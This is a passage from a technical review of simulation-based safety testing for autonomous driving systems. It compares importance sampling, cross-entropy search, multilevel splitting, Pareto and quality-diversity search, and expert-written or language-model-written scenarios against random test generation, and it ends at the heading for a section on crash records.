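Importance sampling makes it possible to run mostly dangerous scenarios and still estimate how often the system would fail in ordinary traffic. The tester draws n tests from a sampling distribution q instead of the traffic distribution f, and corrects for the difference:

estimated failure rate = (1/n) × Σ I(xᵢ) × f(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ).

Here I(xᵢ) is 1 if test xᵢ fails and 0 if it passes. Each test is weighted by f/q, so if a scenario appears a thousand times more often in the tests than in traffic, each of its failures counts as a thousandth of a failure.

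Suppose that q assigns 500 of 1,000 tests to the two dangerous situations in the invented example with the late pedestrian and the low sun.

| | Late pedestrian | Low sun | Everything else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of traffic, f | 0.0001 | 0.0003 | 0.9996 |
| Share of tests, q | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Weight, f/q | 0.0005 | 0.001 | about 2 |
| Expected failures in 1,000 tests | 200 | 300 | 0 |
| Failures × weight | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0 |

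The weighted failures add up to 0.4, and dividing by 1,000 gives the correct rate of 0.0004. The standard error is about 3% of the estimate. Random generation would need about 2.1 million tests to match this precision, and 1,000 random tests would probably produce no failures.

Now suppose the search never found the problem with low sun. The tester uses half the tests on late pedestrians and the other half on everything else. There are again about 500 failures, each with a weight of 0.0001/0.5 = 0.0002, so the estimate is 0.0001, a quarter of the true rate. The standard error is still only 3% of the estimate. The tester can't tell from the number of failures or the standard error that the estimate leaves out most of the risk.

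The estimate is correct on average only if q gives some probability to every failing scenario that can occur in traffic. Even when the average is correct, almost every individual campaign can be badly wrong. If q includes low sun in one test in 100,000, each such test has a weight of 30. About 99 campaigns in 100 will include no such test and will give an estimate of 0.0001. The remaining one will give an estimate of about 0.03, which is 75 times too high.

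This problem also occurs in real experiments. In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (2023), Feng, Sun and colleagues trained surrounding traffic to make dangerous manoeuvres and tried two ways of collecting the training data. When the traffic learned only from situations that its current behaviour produced, it caused more and more crashes during training, but the resulting estimate of the tested car's crash rate was too low. If the traffic stopped trying a manoeuvre that causes crashes, it could never learn about those crashes. The researchers solved this by collecting data with a fixed behaviour instead: the most threatening vehicle made a dangerous manoeuvre with a probability of 1% and otherwise drove normally.

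Uesato and colleagues suggest running random generation alongside importance sampling as a safeguard, and using the random estimate if random generation finds at least several failures. This at most doubles the amount of testing. But it helps only if there are enough random tests to find those failures, which would take roughly 10,000 tests in the invented example.

### How large are the reported speed-ups?

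The simplest estimate of a failure rate is the share of random tests that fail. Getting a standard error of ε times the true rate p takes about (1 − p)/(pε²) tests, so halving the failure rate roughly doubles the number of tests needed. Several groups have tried to reduce this number by learning a better sampling distribution.

In *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation*, O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues (2018) used the cross-entropy method on a simulated highway with five other vehicles, with driving behaviour learned from recorded traffic. They measured a test's danger by its shortest time to collision. After each batch, the method selects the most dangerous tests (1% in the main experiment), weights them by f/q and moves the sampling distribution towards them. The threshold for "dangerous" tightens as the tests become more dangerous, so the method can make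 progress before any test has produced a failure.

O'Kelly and colleagues report that guided search finds 2 to 20 times as many dangerous events as random generation in the same number of tests. They also report a speed-up over driving on real roads of 10 to 300 times the number of processors, but that figure includes gains from the simulator's speed and parallel computing.

The method helped more when events were rarer. For events that occur in about 1 test in 12,000, its standard error was half that of random generation when each used 100,000 tests, so random generation would need about four times as many tests to match it. For events that occur in about 1 test in 540, the method did not improve on random generation.

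These figures leave out another 500,000 simulations (100 batches of 5,000) used to learn the sampling distribution. If random generation had been given those as well, it would have had six times as many tests, more than enough to cancel a fourfold gain. For a second driving agent, which used camera images, learning took only 20,000 simulations, followed by 50,000 for the estimate.

For that second agent, the cross-entropy estimates were lower than the random ones at all four danger thresholds. At one threshold, the estimates were 19 and 43 events per 100,000 tests, with standard errors of 3 and 9, so chance is an unlikely explanation, though the four comparisons share the same tests and are therefore not independent. The sampling distribution O'Kelly and colleagues used may have produced too few tests in part of the dangerous region.

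Norden, O'Kelly and Sinha (2019), in *Efficient Black-box Assessment of Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, tested OpenPilot, Comma AI's commercial driver-assistance system, on a highway in the CARLA simulator. They used adaptive multilevel splitting, which approaches a rare event in stages. The method starts with random tests, discards those safer than a threshold, and replaces them with slightly altered copies of the rest. It then repeats this with stricter thresholds. Multiplying the shares of tests kept at each stage gives the estimated failure rate. For example, if each of four stages keeps a tenth of the tests, the estimate is 0.1⁴, or 1 in 10,000.

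In theory, the relative variance of this method grows with log(1/p) rather than 1/p. If the failure rate falls from one in a thousand to one in a million, this method needs twice as much computation to reach the same precision, while random generation needs a thousand times as much.

OpenPilot came within 0.1 seconds of a collision, or had one, in about 1 test in 10,000. For events this rare, splitting reduced the variance of the estimated rate by a factor of up to 10 compared with random generation. For events more common than about 1 in 1,000, random generation was more efficient. The researchers then trained a neural network to generate scenarios like the dangerous ones and sampled tests from it. This reduced the variance by a factor of about 100, so random generation would need about 100 times as many tests for the same precision.

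Norden and colleagues gave random generation extra tests to make up for those used by splitting, so this comparison is fairer than the one with the cross-entropy method. Their check on accuracy is less firm because the reference value came from only 160,000 random tests. At this failure rate, those tests would contain about 16 failures, which gives the reference value a standard error of about 25%.

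The largest speed-ups come from Feng and colleagues. In 2021 they used a hand-designed model to choose dangerous manoeuvres. In 2023 they trained a neural network to set the probability that the most threatening vehicle attempts one. Ordinary reinforcement learning works poorly for this task because nearly all of its data comes from moments when nothing the other vehicles do could cause a crash. Their "dense" version removes those moments from the training data and links the critical ones together. On a two-lane highway, it skipped 99.8% of the time steps. In a separate test where the only goal was to cause crashes, the same algorithm learned to cause them with the filtered data but made no progress without the filtering.

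The researchers counted the tests needed to estimate a crash rate to within 30%. For a driving model that crashed in 1 of 6.3 million tests, random generation needed 190 million tests and the trained traffic needed 91,000, or about 2,100 times fewer. The trained traffic needed 940 to 2,300 times fewer tests in seven highway settings, and 2,370 times fewer at a roundabout. These counts exclude the training, which ran on 500 processor cores, but the trained traffic also worked on a second driving model without retraining, with a speed-up of about 1,000 times.

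The researchers also tested a real car on two test tracks, with simulated vehicles around it. The estimates took 156 and 117 tests, compared with 25 million and 21 million for random generation. The figures for random generation must be calculations, since 25 million laps of the 4 km highway track would be 100 million km. To keep the number of laps manageable, the researchers used simpler models of the surrounding traffic than in the main simulations. The speed-up of more than 100,000 times therefore applies to that simplified traffic and is not a good guide to the speed-up in realistic traffic.

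The table summarizes these results. The baseline in every row is random generation from the study's ordinary distribution of scenarios. The rates for the test tracks are calculated from the number of random tests required.

| System under test | Failures or dangerous events in random tests | What the study compared | Reported gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents in a racing simulator | 1 in 1,000 | Tests to first failure | 198 times |
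| Agents in a racing simulator | 1 in 1,000 | Tests to estimate the rate within a factor of three | 14 times |
| Two agents on a simulated highway | 1 in 500 to 1 in 80,000 | Dangerous events in the same number of tests | 2 to 20 times |
| OpenPilot in CARLA | 1 in 10,000 | Variance of the estimated rate | About 100 times |
| Driving model on a simulated highway | 1 in 6.3 million | Tests to estimate the rate within 30% | 2,100 times |
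| Real car on test tracks, simplified traffic | About 1 in 800,000 | Tests to estimate the rate within 30% | Over 100,000 times |

### Why these results do not contradict the small gains

Guided search produces the largest gains when failures are very rare. In the dangerous traffic that Feng and colleagues trained for the simulated highway, 0.32% of tests ended in a crash. This was about 20,000 times the rate in ordinary traffic, where one test in 6.3 million ended in a crash and a perfect search could therefore have raised the rate 6.3 million-fold. Failures were much more common in the CARLA trial by Kang and colleagues, where plain random generation already caused them in 6.6% of tests. MDPFuzz raised that share 2.3-fold, to 15.2%, and even a perfect search could have raised it only 15-fold.

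The same applies to estimating a failure rate. To get within 30% of the true rate with 90% confidence, random generation must produce about 30 failures. The agent that Kang and colleagues tested failed in 7.2% of random configurations, so this takes fewer than 400 tests, or about two hours of simulation, and a faster method could save at most those two hours. If only one test in 6.3 million failed, random generation would need about 190 million tests, and a faster method can avoid almost all of them.

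Comparisons within a single study give the clearest evidence that rarity drives the gain, because the system and the method stay the same. Norden et al. and O'Kelly et al. both found that guided sampling lost its advantage once the event happened in more than roughly one or two tests per thousand. That threshold will differ for other methods. Several fuzzers and genetic algorithms beat random generation at failure rates of several percent, but they only had to find failures, which is easier than estimating a rate. On the simulated highway, the factor by which Feng et al. increased crashes per test was about ten times the factor by which they reduced the number of tests needed for an estimate.

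"Random" also means different things in the two groups of studies. Estimating a real-world failure rate requires a model of ordinary traffic, in which dangerous combinations are rare. Fuzzing trials usually sample from the full range of settings, where such combinations are far more common. In the invented crossing described at the start, switching from recorded traffic to uniform sampling raised the failure rate from 1 in 25,000 to 1 in 100, a 250-fold gain without any learning. A developer who only wants to find failures should therefore also compare a guided search with uniform random generation, because a large speed-up over ordinary traffic may have little to do with the guidance.

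## Does guided search find more kinds of failure, or more copies of the same one?

Guided search tends to find new failures close to earlier ones. When Sorokin and colleagues applied NSGA-II to the automated parking system, a test in which the car nearly hit a pedestrian became a parent of similar tests, many of which also scored well and became parents. Within a few generations, variations on one failure can make up most of the population. NSGA-II has a rule for keeping tests different from one another, but it compares their fitness values, not their scenarios. If the car passes equally close at the same speed in two unrelated scenarios, the rule treats them as duplicates, and the algorithm may drop one.

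A search can produce failures with little effort by making small changes to promising tests. *Misbehavior Forecasting for Focused Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) found many near misses in tests that had passed, and minimal changes turned many of these into failures. But a search that stays close to its early tests may never reach failures far from them. Liang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *From Particles to Perils*, argue that this problem gets worse in dense traffic, where failures lie in many separate regions. One CARLA map has 372 points where a vehicle can start, so there are about 2.5 × 10^15 ways to place the tested car and five others, not counting differences in speed or heading. A starting population of a few dozen tests will miss most of the failing regions in a space that large.

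### How a hundred failures become twelve or three

How many kinds of failure a search finds depends on the rule for telling failures apart. In a hypothetical example, a search at a pedestrian crossing produces 100 collisions.

| Rule | Two collisions are distinct if they differ in | Unique failures |
|---|---|---|
| Input | Any starting value, such as the car's speed | 100 |
| Exact trajectory | Any part of the path that the car or pedestrian takes | 100 |
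| Location and braking | The part of the car that hits the pedestrian (four options) or how hard the car is braking (three options) | 12 |
| Cause | The fault that engineers would have to repair | 3 |

Suppose late detection caused 80 of the collisions, a wrong prediction of the pedestrian's path caused 17, and releasing the brake too early caused 3. Another method finds only 20 collisions, in four of the location groups, but they come from the same three faults. The first method finds five times as many failures if the tester counts inputs, three times as many if they count location groups, and the same number if they count causes.

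Counting failures by cause is the most useful approach for repair, but someone has to diagnose each failure, so researchers mostly use rules that a program can apply. Kang and colleagues count crashes as different if they have different starting scenarios or trajectories. They defend this rule with the example of a car that hits the same obstacle from two slightly different positions, once because it misjudged the situation and once because it reacted slowly. The rule would correctly count two failures there, but it would also count two if the car had reacted slowly both times.

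Other rules for counting distinct failures are almost as fine-grained. *Teach-to-Crash* (2026) uses language models to generate collisions. It gives each scenario a "fingerprint" and counts the distinct fingerprints among the failures. In one set-up it averaged 405 distinct fingerprints per run, or 0.90 per scenario. An existing generator, ChatScene, produced 199, although its scenarios were almost as varied (a novelty score of 0.522, compared with 0.539). Varied tests therefore don't necessarily produce varied failures. The counts also don't show whether the two methods found the same fingerprints.

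Coarser rules for telling failures apart give much smaller counts. In *Dynasto*, Humeniuk, Hamdaqa and colleagues (2026) tested two driving agents on a simulated two-lane highway with one hostile vehicle. They counted only collisions in which that vehicle had left the agent a safe distance. Their program removed near-duplicates by comparing the two vehicles' relative positions and speeds over the last eight steps before impact, which left about 200 unique failures per agent.

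The program then translated each failure into a sequence of events, such as "the other vehicle cuts in, slows down in the same lane, collision". It measured the difference between two sequences by counting the events it had to insert, delete or replace to turn one into the other. Finally, it linked each failure to the failures most similar to it and looked for tightly connected groups. The 200 failures formed about 12 groups. That number depends partly on human judgement, because Humeniuk and colleagues adjusted the method until it matched how people had sorted about 100 scenarios into seven groups.

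The choice of rule changed the comparison with random generation. Reinforcement learning first taught the hostile vehicle to cause collisions. Either a genetic algorithm or random generation then chose new starting positions, lanes and speeds from which to replay its manoeuvres. On one of the two agents, the genetic algorithm produced 31% more unique failures than random generation. It also produced slightly more groups, but the difference was not statistically significant. Varying the starting conditions clearly helped to find new kinds of failure, but there is little evidence that guiding the variation helped further.

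Failures in the same group may not share a cause. Kang and colleagues checked this for the walking robot by examining two crashes from each of two trajectory groups. In one group the robot lost its footing at low speed and fell forwards, and in the other it fell backwards. This is encouraging, but four crashes are too few to settle the question. Oracle labels are a worse guide to cause. *Bug2Scenario* analyses 169 failing DriveFuzz runs, which carry 259 labels of only four types, so a label such as "left the lane" can cover many different faults, and one fault can trigger several labels.

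Some researchers measure how far apart failures are instead of grouping them. The survey *Generative AI for Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) lists measures based on collision angles, relative speeds and points of impact. *Assessing the Quality of Concrete Scenarios Generated from Scenario Classes* (Putze, de Graaff and colleagues, 2026) combines the distances between scenarios into one score for a whole collection and proves which desirable properties each version of the score has. But distance between inputs is only a substitute for differences in behaviour. *Does road diversity really matter in testing automated driving systems?* (Klikovits, Riccio and colleagues, 2026) examines the common assumption that differently shaped roads make a car behave differently.

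### Why a Pareto front cannot fill a failing region

Sorokin and colleagues argue that some searches cannot cover a failing region even in principle. Their argument rests on two assumptions:

- The search optimises several numerical fitness functions at once, using Pareto dominance.
- The oracle marks as failing a region of fitness values that has as many dimensions as there are fitness functions.

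The parking system meets both. Each test can be plotted by how close the car came to the pedestrian and how fast it was moving at that moment. The oracle has a threshold for each measure, so the failures fill an area of the plot. NSGA-II looks for the Pareto front, the set of tests that no other test dominates. For any given distance, only the fastest approach can be on the front, so the front is a curve along the edge of the failing area. A test in the middle of the area is also a failure, but the search moves away from it because other tests are both closer and faster.

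The same happens with the scenario parameters. The parking scenario has three, so its failing region is a volume, while the tests on the front lie at most on a surface within it. In general, with m fitness functions and n parameters, the front has at most m − 1 dimensions and the matching tests at most n − 1. As the number of random tests grows, they gradually fill the whole failing region, while more tests on the front fill in only the surface.

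The argument doesn't cover searches with a single fitness function, although these can cluster even more tightly around one best test. A plain collision oracle can also break the second assumption. If every collision has a distance of zero, all failures lie on a line in the chart instead of filling an area. The search still covers the failures poorly, because the front then shrinks to the single fastest collision.

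A more important gap is that the argument covers only where the search ends up, whereas testers normally keep every failure found along the way, including those from early generations that were still spread out. Sorokin and colleagues did this in their experiment. The theory therefore gives a reason to expect poor coverage, but how poor it is has to be measured.

Pareto search makes sense when the tester wants the Pareto front itself, which is the set of best trade-offs between competing aims. *TESTNAV* (2026) looks for disturbances that degrade a system's performance as much as possible while changing its input as little as possible. In one comparison over ten runs, TESTNAV scored 0.704 for how much of the front it recovered and how soon, compared with 0.510 for random search.

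### The parking experiment

To measure coverage, Sorokin and colleagues ran their grid of 15,625 parking tests and used the combinations that failed as a reference set for the failing region. The paper gives the grid's running time as about 43 hours in one passage and 86.8 hours in another.

Their coverage measure is the average distance from each reference failure to the nearest failure that a method found:

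coverage distance = (1/|Z|) × Σ (distance from z to the nearest point in A).

Here Z is the reference set, |Z| is its size, A is the set of failures found, and the sum runs over every z in Z. A lower score is better. Suppose there is one parameter and the reference failures are at 1, 2, 3, 8 and 9. A search that finds the failures at 1, 2 and 3 has distances of 0, 0, 0, 5 and 6, so its score is 11/5 = 2.2. Random generation finds only two failures, at 2 and 8, but its distances are 1, 0, 1, 0 and 1, so its score is 3/5 = 0.6. The search's score would stay at 2.2 however many more failures it found between 1 and 3.

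The experiment compared random generation with three searches: standard NSGA-II, a diversified version of it, and OMOPSO. The diversified version also rewards distance from earlier tests and replaces the worst tests in each generation with random ones. OMOPSO is a particle swarm method that moves a set of tests through the parameter space towards the best positions found so far. Each method had ten runs of 2,000 tests.

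Three increasingly strict oracles evaluated the same tests. To count a test as a failure, the loosest required the car to be moving at more than 1 m/s at its closest point to the pedestrian. The other two required more than 2 m/s and a closer approach. The table shows the average coverage distance and, in brackets, the p-value for the difference from random generation. A p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if the two methods were really equal. Sorokin and colleagues call a difference significant if its p-value is below 0.05.

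| Oracle | Share of grid that fails | Random generation | NSGA-II | Diversified NSGA-II | Particle swarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loosest | 3.6% | 0.073 | 0.231 (0.0019) | 0.153 (0.0019) | 0.106 (0.0019) |
| Middle | 0.6% | 0.171 | 0.338 (0.0019) | 0.243 (0.083) | 0.326 (0.0097) |
| Strictest | 0.4% | 0.272 | 0.438 (0.0839) | 0.313 (0.4921) | 0.451 (0.0488) |

Random generation has the best average coverage of the failing region in every row, although it found far fewer failures than NSGA-II. In one run under the loosest oracle, NSGA-II found 429 failures and random generation found 89. Under the strictest oracle, they found 111 and 10. NSGA-II's failures were clustered, while the random ones were scattered across the failing region. The particle swarm found only 57 failures under the loosest oracle but covered the region better than NSGA-II.

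According to the paper's introduction, NSGA-II was worse than random generation under the loosest oracle and equal to it under the other two, but the p-values show that it was also significantly worse under the middle oracle. The particle swarm's disadvantage disappears under the strictest oracle, according to the text, but its p-value there is 0.0488, just below the significance threshold. With nine comparisons in the table, a result this close could easily be due to chance.

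The apparent tie between NSGA-II and random generation under the strictest oracle is also doubtful. The paper names a test for independent runs, but the researchers probably used one for matched pairs, because 0.0019 is the lowest p-value such a test can give with ten runs (2/1,024). Nothing in the design suggests that the runs were matched. Random generation covered the region better in 77% of all pairings of a random run with an NSGA-II run, which gives a p-value of about 0.04 in a test for independent runs. Random generation therefore clearly covered the region better than NSGA-II under two oracles and probably did under the third. No search covered it significantly better than random generation under any of the three.

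The diversified version closed 49% to 75% of the gap between NSGA-II and random generation, depending on the oracle. Part of this gain may come from the random tests it adds to each generation of the search. Random generation overtook it only after about 500 tests under the middle oracle and 1,500 under the strictest, so a tester who can run fewer tests than that might prefer the diversified version.

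### How far the parking result reaches

Three parameters are very few. With six, a grid of the same resolution would need 244 million tests, or about 77 years at ten seconds each. For larger problems, Sorokin and colleagues suggest using a fast approximation of the system, or mathematical test problems with a known failing region. They also tested a classifier of handwritten digits. Random generation covered the failures significantly better than all three searches there, but failures were even easier to find, making up 18% to 27% of the reference tests.

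Random generation could find the failures in both systems. Even under the strictest parking oracle, 2,000 random tests should contain about eight failures. If only one test in a million failed, 2,000 random tests would almost certainly contain no failures, and a search that found a single one would cover more of the failure region than random testing would.

The measure also doesn't reflect how soon a method finds its failures. Sorokin and colleagues report that NSGA-II found its first failure in iteration 1.5 to 4.5 on average, compared with 5 to 10 for random generation, but they don't define an iteration for random generation. If an iteration means 40 tests, as it does for NSGA-II, the random result for the loosest oracle is odd. At a failure rate of 3.6%, the first failure should take about 28 tests, not five batches of 40.

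A method with good coverage can still miss a cause of failure. Each reference failure has equal weight, so missing a separate fault that affects only a small part of the failing region hardly changes the score. Coverage matters most when engineers fit a simple rule, such as "fails when the road curves sharply", to the failing tests, because the rule may be too narrow if all the tests come from one part of the region.

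Studies that measure the variety of tests without a reference set disagree on whether guided search produces more of it than random search. Sorokin and colleagues cite later work by the AmbieGen team in which random search produced more varied tests than NSGA-II on a lane-keeping system. Ebadi and colleagues had found the opposite for their evolutionary search on Apollo. The two groups measured variety differently and tested different systems.

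### Methods that reward variety

A search can avoid clustering by making variety its goal. Novelty search drops the fitness function and favours tests that differ from earlier ones, but these tests are not necessarily dangerous.

Quality-diversity methods look for tests that are both dangerous and different from each other. In the crossing example, a tester might sort tests by the car's speed when it is closest to the pedestrian (ten bands) and by the pedestrian's position at that moment (four zones), which gives 40 cells. MAP-Elites, the best-known method, stores the most dangerous test found so far in each cell. It repeatedly picks a stored test, changes it slightly, runs the new version and keeps it only if its cell is empty or holds a less dangerous test. Copies of the same collision therefore fill only one cell. *CaDRE* (2024) applies this kind of search to driving scenarios based on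 recorded trajectories.

The early evidence comes from robotics. In *Robots that can adapt like animals* (2014), MAP-Elites filled 68% of the cells for a simulated six-legged robot after a million tests, compared with 38% for random sampling. In *A Quality Diversity Approach to Automatically Generating Human-Robot Interaction Scenarios* (2020), MAP-Elites again filled more cells than random search. It also filled more than CMA-ES, which optimises only for quality and concentrated on a few high-scoring areas.

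According to the 2020 study, random search did poorly because it sampled the parameters evenly, but many different settings led to similar behaviour, so its results clustered in a small part of the map. This helps to reconcile the robot results with the parking experiment, because each method did well when coverage was measured over the space it is designed to spread tests across. Sorokin and colleagues measured coverage of the inputs, which random generation samples evenly, while the robot studies measured coverage of behaviour, which MAP-Elites is built to vary. Sorokin and colleagues left MAP-Elites out of their experiment because it does not use Pareto dominance, so their results are not evidence against it.

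*Two is Better Than One* (Biagiola, Stocco and colleagues, 2023) used MAP-Elites to generate roads for testing lane-keeping software. It sorted the tests by features of the road and of the car's behaviour to avoid reporting the same failure repeatedly. The study compared simulators, not search methods.

Recent driving trials that include random generation give mixed results. In the CARLA trial by Kang and colleagues, the quality-diversity method QDFuzz found more crashes than random generation but fewer trajectory groups, and statistical tests showed no significant difference on either measure. A quality-diversity method can therefore fail to find more variety than random generation. In this trial, the reason may be that QDFuzz's cells did not match the trajectory groups used to judge it.

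*Causality-aware Safety Testing for Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) reports a much larger gain for Causal-Fuzzer, which guides its search with a model of how traffic situations and driving actions lead to violations. The paper counts each distinct combination of situation, action and violation as one kind. Over four scenarios, Causal-Fuzzer found 134% more kinds than the best of three baselines. In one scenario, random generation tried more combinations of situation and action but found only 7 violations, compared with 110 for Causal-Fuzzer. The figures are averages of only two runs. Counting kinds by the same causal categories that guide the search may favour Causal-Fuzzer.

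Liang and colleagues build variety into the choice of starting positions. Their method, PtoP, first picks a starting scenario far from all those already run. A neural network trained on earlier near misses estimates how dangerous each road user's starting position is. PtoP then moves the positions towards greater danger while pushing them away from one another. Another search, such as reinforcement learning, controls the traffic from there. In CARLA, PtoP raised the rate of safety violations by up to 27.7% over the baselines, scenario diversity by 9.6% and coverage of the map by 16.8%. The gain in diversity is modest, but PtoP achieved it without lowering the rate of violations.

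## How does automated generation compare with tests written by experts?

Nearly every search described so far varied a situation that a person had already chosen. MAP-Elites can spread its tests over every combination of car speed and pedestrian position at a crossing, but it cannot add roadworks to a template that has none, as a person writing tests could. Few published studies seem to measure whether people find more failures than a program with the same budget, so most of the evidence is indirect.

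### What experts write

Experts usually base their tests on existing material. Some start with accident typologies, such as those published by the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which sort past crashes by what the vehicles were doing just beforehand. Others use consumer test protocols, such as those of Euro NCAP. Parashar and Fan (2026), in *Scenario Generation for Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems Using Real-World Failure Records*, explain that experts study past crashes to define templates for these protocols, such as a car in front that brakes. The experts then pick a few parameters, such as speed, and vary them over a uniform range.

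Other tests come from requirements. If the software must stop at red lights, an engineer might write a test in which the light changes when the car has barely enough room to stop. Engineers can also take an accident or a near miss from road trials and rebuild it in the simulator.

In *Text2Scenario*, Cai, Bai and colleagues (2025) collected 92 test descriptions: 23 from NHTSA, 17 from C-NCAP (the Chinese counterpart of Euro NCAP) and 52 written by testing experts. A description may be only a sentence or two long, but turning it into a script that a simulator can run takes much more work. They report that even a basic scenario in which one car follows another can need more than 200 lines, and that scripts vary considerably between developers.

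### Tests that are meant to pass

The number of new failures found is a poor measure of many expert-written tests, because they are regression tests. After engineers repair a fault, they often keep the scenario that exposed it and rerun it whenever the software changes. If 300 such tests pass, they have found no new failures, but the developer has learned that the changed software handles all 300 scenarios without failing.

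Random generation is bad at detecting old faults that return. If such a fault makes one random test in 1,000 fail, a batch of 300 random tests has a 74% chance of missing it. A stored scenario that triggers the fault exposes it in a single run, as long as the simulator gives the same result each time.

Stored scenarios cover only known situations. *Validation of Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) makes this criticism of simulation testing in general and adds that scenario banks are not comprehensive enough to validate an autonomous system.

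Consumer protocols also let buyers compare cars, which works only if every car faces the same tests. A search that adapted to each car would probably find more failures, but the scores would not be comparable. Parashar and Fan note, however, that a fixed protocol does not target the weaknesses of any particular car.

### Direct comparisons with people

Some of the earliest work on this question tested automated parking. Wegener and Bühler, in *Evaluation of Different Fitness Functions for the Evolutionary Testing*, describe a program that generates parking scenarios, runs the parking system on them and scores the quality of each manoeuvre. Bühler and Wegener (2004), in *Automatic Testing of an Autonomous Parking System Using Evolutionary Computation*, found that the search converged faster with a fitness function based on area than with one based on distance. This result compares two human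 choices about how to guide a search, so it doesn't show how the search compares with a human tester.

Bühler and Wegener (2008), in *Evolutionary functional testing*, applied evolutionary search to two automotive systems and found it effective at exposing faults. For one of the systems, they also compared it quantitatively with manual and random test selection. One system is a narrow basis for general claims about human and automated testing, because the result may depend on the system and the testers' skill.

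Two later papers describe how search worked in industry. Vos, Lindlar and colleagues (2013), in *Evolutionary functional black-box testing in an industrial setting*, ran case studies at the carmaker Daimler and the engineering firm Berner & Mattner. They concluded that evolutionary testing could be used in real development projects, but that writing fitness functions took a lot of time. This effort discouraged wider use, although the results sometimes justified it. Gladisch, Heinz and colleagues (2019), in *Search-based Testing in Automated Driving Control Applications*, report that search at the supplier Bosch found relevant errors and gave developers useful feedback, but that engineers needed better tools for writing specifications. Both papers support the claim that search is practical more strongly than the claim that it finds more failures than people do.

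There is also evidence that search can find failures that people have missed. *Search-based Software Testing Driven by Automatically Generated and Manually Defined Fitness Functions* (2022) cites earlier work in which search detected failures that domain experts could not find by manual testing. The engineers who reviewed four of the failures FITEST found had not known about them either. But to know which approach finds more failures, we would also need to know how many failures engineers find that search misses.

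The closest comparison with full numbers is the aviation trial by Moss and colleagues, in which the developers' own kind of test found no failures and adaptive stress testing found thousands. However, the developers' tests were not written to expose failures, and many of the failures that adaptive stress testing found came from repeated waypoints, which a real flight procedure would probably not contain.

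A convincing trial for autonomous driving would give several experts and several automated methods the same system, simulator and oracle. It would report which failures each side missed and whether the experts could see the results of their early tests before writing more. *Tester Interactivity makes a Difference in Search-Based Software Testing* (2015), a controlled experiment from another field, is a partial model. It compares tests from an interactive search tool with tests from manual exploration to determine whether both examine the same type of behaviour.

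The trial would also have to report results per test and per hour. In the study by Cai and colleagues, experts needed more than ten minutes to write each script, so one person would write fewer than 72 in 12 hours. By contrast, random generation ran more than 2,000 tests in the CARLA trial by Kang and colleagues. An expert could find many more failures per test but fewer per hour, unless a program automatically varied each script.

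### Expert choices inside automated search

A method called "automated" may still depend heavily on people, who choose the template, the parameter ranges, the fitness function and the threshold for failure. Any of these choices can matter more than the search algorithm.

The invented crossing shows how much one range can matter. The software fails there only when the car's speed, the pedestrian's pace and the car's distance are all in critical ranges, which for distance means under 33 m. Suppose a tester first lets the distance vary from 25 to 105 m, then narrows the range to 25 to 33 m after an expert points out that the main danger is pedestrians who step out late.

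| Distance range | Share of speeds that fail | Share of walking speeds that fail | Share of distances that fail | Failure rate p | Mean wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 to 105 m | 1/4 | 1/5 | 1/10 | 1 in 200 | 200 tests |
| 25 to 33 m | 1/4 | 1/5 | 1 | 1 in 20 | 20 tests |

Narrowing the range raises the failure rate tenfold, although the tests are still random and the software has not changed. If a developer ran a guided search on the narrow range and random generation on the wide one, the search would appear ten times better even if its guidance had no effect. Narrowing the range also reduces the maximum improvement a perfect search could achieve over random generation, from 200-fold to 20-fold.

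If the expert's advice is incomplete, testers who follow it can miss faults. Suppose the software also ignores pedestrians who start crossing when the car is more than 90 m away, and so hits slow walkers who are still in the lane when it arrives. Tests from the narrow range cannot reveal this second fault, however many the tester runs.

Automated generators contain many rules written by people. *Generating and Characterizing Scenarios for Safety Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (Ghodsi, Hari and colleagues, 2021) simulates ordinary freeway traffic and then turns one or two nearby vehicles into attackers. The program picks the vehicle closest to the tested car after three seconds and, half the time, the second closest as well. These vehicles then drive towards the tested car for three to five seconds, within set limits on steering and acceleration. One computer produced about 240 scenarios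 an hour, with up to 80 accidents. These handwritten rules were therefore largely responsible for a failure rate of up to one in three, without any learning from earlier accidents. Ghodsi and colleagues estimate that an ideal driver could have avoided more than 90% of the accidents by acting about two seconds beforehand.

In the trial by Chang and colleagues, too, part of the cross-entropy search's lead in the single lane probably came from a manoeuvre that a person had written.

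Expert guidance can also mislead a search. *Search-based Software Testing Driven by Automatically Generated and Manually Defined Fitness Functions* warns that a hand-written fitness function is biased and may concentrate the search where there are no failures. Its method, ATheNA, therefore combines a hand-written function with an automatically generated one.

### Language models as script writers

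Language models can take over part of the expert's work by turning written descriptions into simulator scripts. In Text2Scenario, a language model first identifies the elements of a description, such as junction type, weather and other vehicles' movements. A conventional program then assembles matching pieces of script from a library that people prepared. Cai and colleagues compared three language models with four testing engineers, of whom three had two years of experience and one had more than four. The last column below assumes that a new attempt is as likely to succeed as the first.

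| Script writer | Scripts that ran | Time per attempt | Time per runnable script |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human experts | Nearly all | Over 600 seconds | Over 600 seconds |
| GPT-4 | 87% | 55 seconds | 63 seconds |
| GPT-3.5 | 20% | 15 seconds | 74 seconds |
| Yi-34B-Chat | 5% | 130 seconds | 40 minutes |

With GPT-4, the system produced runnable scripts about ten times as fast as the experts. Yi-34B-Chat took less time than the experts per attempt but about four times as long per runnable script. The experts had an advantage because they could test and correct their scripts until they worked, while the language models got no feedback. All three models are several generations old, so current ones would probably do better.

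A script that runs can still contain the wrong scenario. GPT-4 identified 92% of the elements correctly overall, but only 74% of the instructions for other road users to yield, speed up or slow down, and 77% of those about keeping or changing lanes. These movements often decide whether a scenario is dangerous. When a description mentioned a vehicle cutting in from a lane of stationary traffic, a language model sometimes placed only one vehicle in that lane. However, fifteen students who watched videos of 23 scenarios gave them an average of 0.97 out of 1 for matching the text.

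Cai and colleagues then ran four driving systems on 368 scenarios generated from the 92 descriptions and recorded 533 violations: 205 breaches of traffic rules, 150 collisions and 178 timeouts. Some of the timeouts may not be driving failures, because the link between Apollo and the simulator sometimes lost its connection. The study did not count the violations that the experts' own scripts or random scenarios would have caused, so it shows that a language model can save experts time, but not that it finds more failures. People also wrote the descriptions, so they deserve much of the credit for the violations found.

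### Scenarios from crash records

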